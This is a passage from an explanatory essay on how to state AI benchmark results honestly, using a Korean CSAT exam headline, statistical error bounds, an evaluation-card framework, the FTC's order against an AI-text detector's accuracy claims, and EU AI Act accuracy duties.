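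Salaudeen and colleagues consider it much safer to conclude that the model can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, because they think olympiad problems often involve advanced undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. That premise is doubtful, since contestants are schoolchildren and can solve the problems without university mathematics. The conclusion may well be true of a model that has read the textbooks, but testing it on fifty textbook questions would give better evidence than its olympiad results.

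The case against the "human expert" claim could also be more specific. If the objection is only that the contest doesn't test adaptability, a defender could reply that hard olympiad problems require some. A more specific objection is that the contest leaves out much of what mathematicians do, such as choosing a problem worth solving, working on it for months without knowing whether it has a solution, and finding the error in a colleague's proof. Testers can try the model on tasks like these.

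### Rewriting the exam headline

The headline in The Korea Times was "It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math CSAT questions".

The headline's "AI tool" is too vague, because the reporter tried three products, which got 74, 71 and 60 questions right. The headline is true only of Claude Opus 5.5. A claim below it, that "even free versions" have top-tier accuracy, is hard to reconcile with free ChatGPT's 70% in mathematics.

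"All English" is wrong because the reporter left out the listening questions. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't considers AI to draft future CSAT English section* (2026) reports that the previous year's English paper had 45 questions. If the format was the same this year, the 28 reading questions made up less than two thirds of the paper.

"Only minutes" relies on the model's own estimate. The reporter could have timed the test with a phone. Without a measured time, it is better to leave the speed out of the headline or attribute the estimate to the model.

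With these changes, the headline becomes "Claude Opus 5.5 gets every CSAT mathematics and English reading question right". It has 12 words, two fewer than the original. The first paragraph of the article could add that the model ran at its "High" effort setting and used Python to check two of its answers.

This headline is only about the questions on the paper. To extend it to other questions of the same kind, we need an upper bound on the model's error rate $e$. The 95% bound is the rate at which a perfect score on 74 randomly chosen questions would have only a 5% chance:

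$$(1-e)^{74} = 0.05, \qquad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/74} \approx 0.040$$

The error rate is therefore probably below 4%. The bounds for each subject are higher, about 6.3% for mathematics and 10% for English reading, because each subject has fewer questions. A model with a 6.3% error rate would get all 30 questions on a student's mathematics paper right only about one time in seven. So the perfect score doesn't rule out a model that usually makes at least one mistake per mathematics paper.

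Choosing the best of three products also weakens the result a little, since three tries give more chances of a lucky perfect score. Allowing for this raises the overall bound from 4% to about 5.4%.

### What the perfect score leaves open

The 4% bound applies only to questions drawn at random from the same population. All 74 came from a single year's exam, and the difficulty changes from year to year. In November 2025, only 3.11% of students got the top grade in English, the lowest share since the present grading system began in 2018. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the exam's writers had replaced 19 of the 45 English questions during drafting, which disrupted their checks on difficulty. A model with a low error rate on these 74 questions could have a higher one on an exam like that. The education ministry is also considering having AI draft the English passages, so future questions may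 differ in other ways.

The result is also weak evidence of ability in other subjects. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got a perfect score on the previous exam with two science electives, Chemistry I and Life Science I. According to The Korea Times, it missed questions in Physics I and a social studies subject on a broader version of the test.

A second run could easily turn out differently. A model with a 99% chance of answering each question correctly would get all 74 right in only about 48% of its runs, if its mistakes were independent. One perfect run is therefore not enough to distinguish a model that is always right from one that makes at least one mistake in about half its runs.

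The test conditions probably also mattered. Perplexity left two questions unanswered, one with a chart and one with a function graph, because it couldn't reliably recover the pictures from the PDF files. If Opus 5.5's software hadn't let it convert the pages into images, it too might have lost marks on questions it could solve.

The timings are also too rough to rank the products by speed. Free ChatGPT took about 10 seconds on the English questions, and Perplexity took an estimated 20 seconds or less.

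### Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card

Jo and Wilson, who adapted the psychologists' response-time model to AI, want evaluators to publish an "Evaluation Card" that explains, under four headings, how they got from a set of answers to a conclusion about ability.

The first is the meaning of capability, or what a higher score is supposed to indicate. Most evaluations average the results, which treats every question as equally informative. Another approach gives more credit for harder questions, and a third estimates separate skills. For example, Perplexity's only wrong answer on the Korean exam was to a question about the area of a triangle inside a hexagonal prism, which requires reading a diagram and doing a calculation. According to Perplexity's later explanation, it hadn't completed a reliable calculation and might also have misread the diagram. An average records one lost mark either way.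 A model of separate skills would use the other questions to estimate which skill was missing.

Under the second heading, task structure, evaluators state whether the questions fall into meaningful groups. The Korean exam has at least two, mathematics and English reading, and its total of 74 combines them. Free ChatGPT's total of 60 is much less useful than its separate scores of 28 out of 28 and 32 out of 46.

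The third heading covers systematic variation. Jo and Wilson write the result on question $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the observed result and $\theta_i$ is the model's underlying ability on that question. The next three terms are the effects of the wording $x_i$, the settings $h$ and the context $c$, such as earlier messages in the conversation. The dots stand for other such effects, and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. Asking more questions averages out the noise, but it doesn't remove an effect that is the same every time. If Opus 5.5 does better at "High" effort than at its other settings, asking another 74 questions at "High" wouldn't reveal it. Evaluators should therefore list what they varied and what they held fixed.

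The last heading is robustness checks, which means analysing the same answers under a different theory of capability. Jo and Wilson did this with seven open models on eight tasks, and some of their conclusions depended on the theory. One small Qwen model had equal accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on one of them, because that task's questions were easier. Estimates of the models' social reasoning also rose markedly when the analysis allowed for the possibility that some failures came from a lack of world knowledge.

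### A template to fill in

The card deals mainly with interpretation, but a reader who wants to repeat the test or decide whether it applies to their own case also needs its practical details. A good start is to state the measurement in one line. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) suggests describing any measurement as an amount of a concept in a population of instances. For the Korean exam, that could be the share of correct answers among this year's mathematics and English reading questions.

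The template below has Reynolds's five fields for stating a claim, plus the number of attempts, the cost and the comparison. The right-hand column shows the entries for the exam.

| Field | What to write | The Korean exam |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Exact model name and any product built around it | Claude Opus 5.5, paid version |
| Harness | Prompts, tools, memory and web access | One short prompt, image conversion and Python; web access not reported |
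| Tasks | How many, from where, and what was left out | 28 English reading and 46 mathematics questions from the CSAT; no listening or other subjects |
| Attempts | Runs per task and how they count | One run reported |
| Effort and cost | Effort setting, time or tokens, and price | "High"; under five minutes by the model's estimate; cost not reported |
| Comparison | Other systems or people, and their conditions | Two free products with different settings; no people tested alongside |
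| Uncertainty | An interval or bound, and what it assumes | Error rate below 4% for questions drawn at random from the same population |
| Untested conditions | Differences most likely to change the result | Repeated runs, harder years, poor scans, other effort settings |
| Date | When the test took place and when the tasks became public | November 2026, just after the exam |

It is useful to write "Not reported" because readers then know that web access could have affected the result. If the entry is left blank, they might think the model had no web access.

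### An accuracy figure from the wrong kind of text

Advertisers can get into legal trouble for claims broader than their evidence. Workado, an American company, sold a tool called AI Content Detector, which estimated whether a person or an AI program had written a text. It advertised the tool as 98% accurate, or in some places 98.3%. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, objected that the figure was based on a different kind of text than Workado's customers usually submitted.

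According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2025), students in Norway built the model behind Workado's tool for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it to detect machine-written academic text, using research abstracts, half by people and half by ChatGPT, and published its results on both academic and non-academic text. Workado advertised the academic result, although it promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing and did no tests of its own on such text. On a mix of human-written and AI-written non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%. It recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written non-academic text.

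The FTC was less careful with these figures in its publicity. In its April 2025 announcement, the FTC called 53% the tool's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, and an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the model caught, which leaves out how it treated human writing. If the 74.5% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the share of human texts that the model classified correctly would be

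$$2 \times 74.5\% - 53.2\% = 95.8\%$$

A tool with these results would wrongly flag the work of about one in 24 human writers as AI-written, whereas a coin toss would flag half. That difference matters greatly to a student whose teacher uses the tool. The comparison with a coin toss is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether a detector would flag AI-written copy, which is the context in which the complaint made it. In both cases, the advertised 98% was far too high for everyday text.

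The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. The *Decision and Order* allows Workado to make claims about how well its detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. Workado must keep the test data and records of how it avoided overlap between training and test data and why the test data suited the expected uses. It must also email its customers about the settlement. The order normally lasts 20 years, and each violation of such an order can cost up to $53,088. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

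Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to also require independent testing, and one wanted Workado to publish the tool's efficacy on its website. The FTC declined both requests, saying the order already dealt adequately with the problem. The order applies only to Workado, but the law against deceptive practices applies to other companies too. A developer can therefore test its own product, as long as the evidence is sound and fits the claim.

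### Declaring accuracy in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to declare that level, with the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. If a detector like Workado's counted as high-risk, its instructions would presumably have to warn that non-academic text could affect its accuracy.

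These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Stand-alone systems include those used for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing-industry association.

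The Act doesn't specify what counts as "appropriate", so a provider has to justify its choice of metric and test cases. A single accuracy percentage could satisfy a careless reader, but it doesn't show how many of the errors are missed AI text and how many are false accusations. A system that marked entrance exams for universities would probably be high-risk, but a chatbot wouldn't be high-risk just because a newspaper had it take one.

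### Can a careful claim be readable?

One could object that nobody will read a nine-row table, and that so many qualifications hide real progress. Jo and Wilson discuss a related view, that benchmarks are tools for quick engineering decisions and a simple average is good enough. It often is for a team comparing tonight's version of a model with last night's. But the same average can mislead readers of an advertisement or a policy report, who don't know what the team took for granted.

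A writer can keep the full table available and include in the claim only the qualifications that would change what a reader expects or does. The exam headline needs the word "reading", because without it readers would assume that the model had passed the listening test. The Python checks can go in the article. Salaudeen and colleagues also suggest weighting the evidence by the possible harm, so a claim about reasoning in medical triage needs much stronger support than one about puzzle games. The possible harm also matters when deciding which qualifications to include.

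A specific limit is usually better than vague caution. "Opus 5.5 may show signs of strong mathematical ability" is so vague that no result could contradict it. "Opus 5.5 probably gets fewer than 7% of questions like these wrong" is more confident and more useful, and a second test could refute it.

A cautious claim can also mislead if it leaves out what has changed. After GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on the previous CSAT, industry experts told The Korea Times that standardised exams alone are not enough to judge a model's potential. This is true, and was also true in 2023, when GPT-4 got only about half of the exam's Korean questions right. Readers who saw only the warning would not learn that a model had since got full marks in eight subjects.

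The warning that Astra may have seen the questions before could similarly lead readers to conclude that models need to memorise this exam to do well on it. Opus 5.5's result in November is strong evidence against that, at least for mathematics and English reading. One sentence can include both the warning and the progress: "GPT-6 Astra got full marks in eight CSAT subjects on questions it may have seen before, and Claude Opus 5.5 has since done the same in mathematics and English reading on a new exam."
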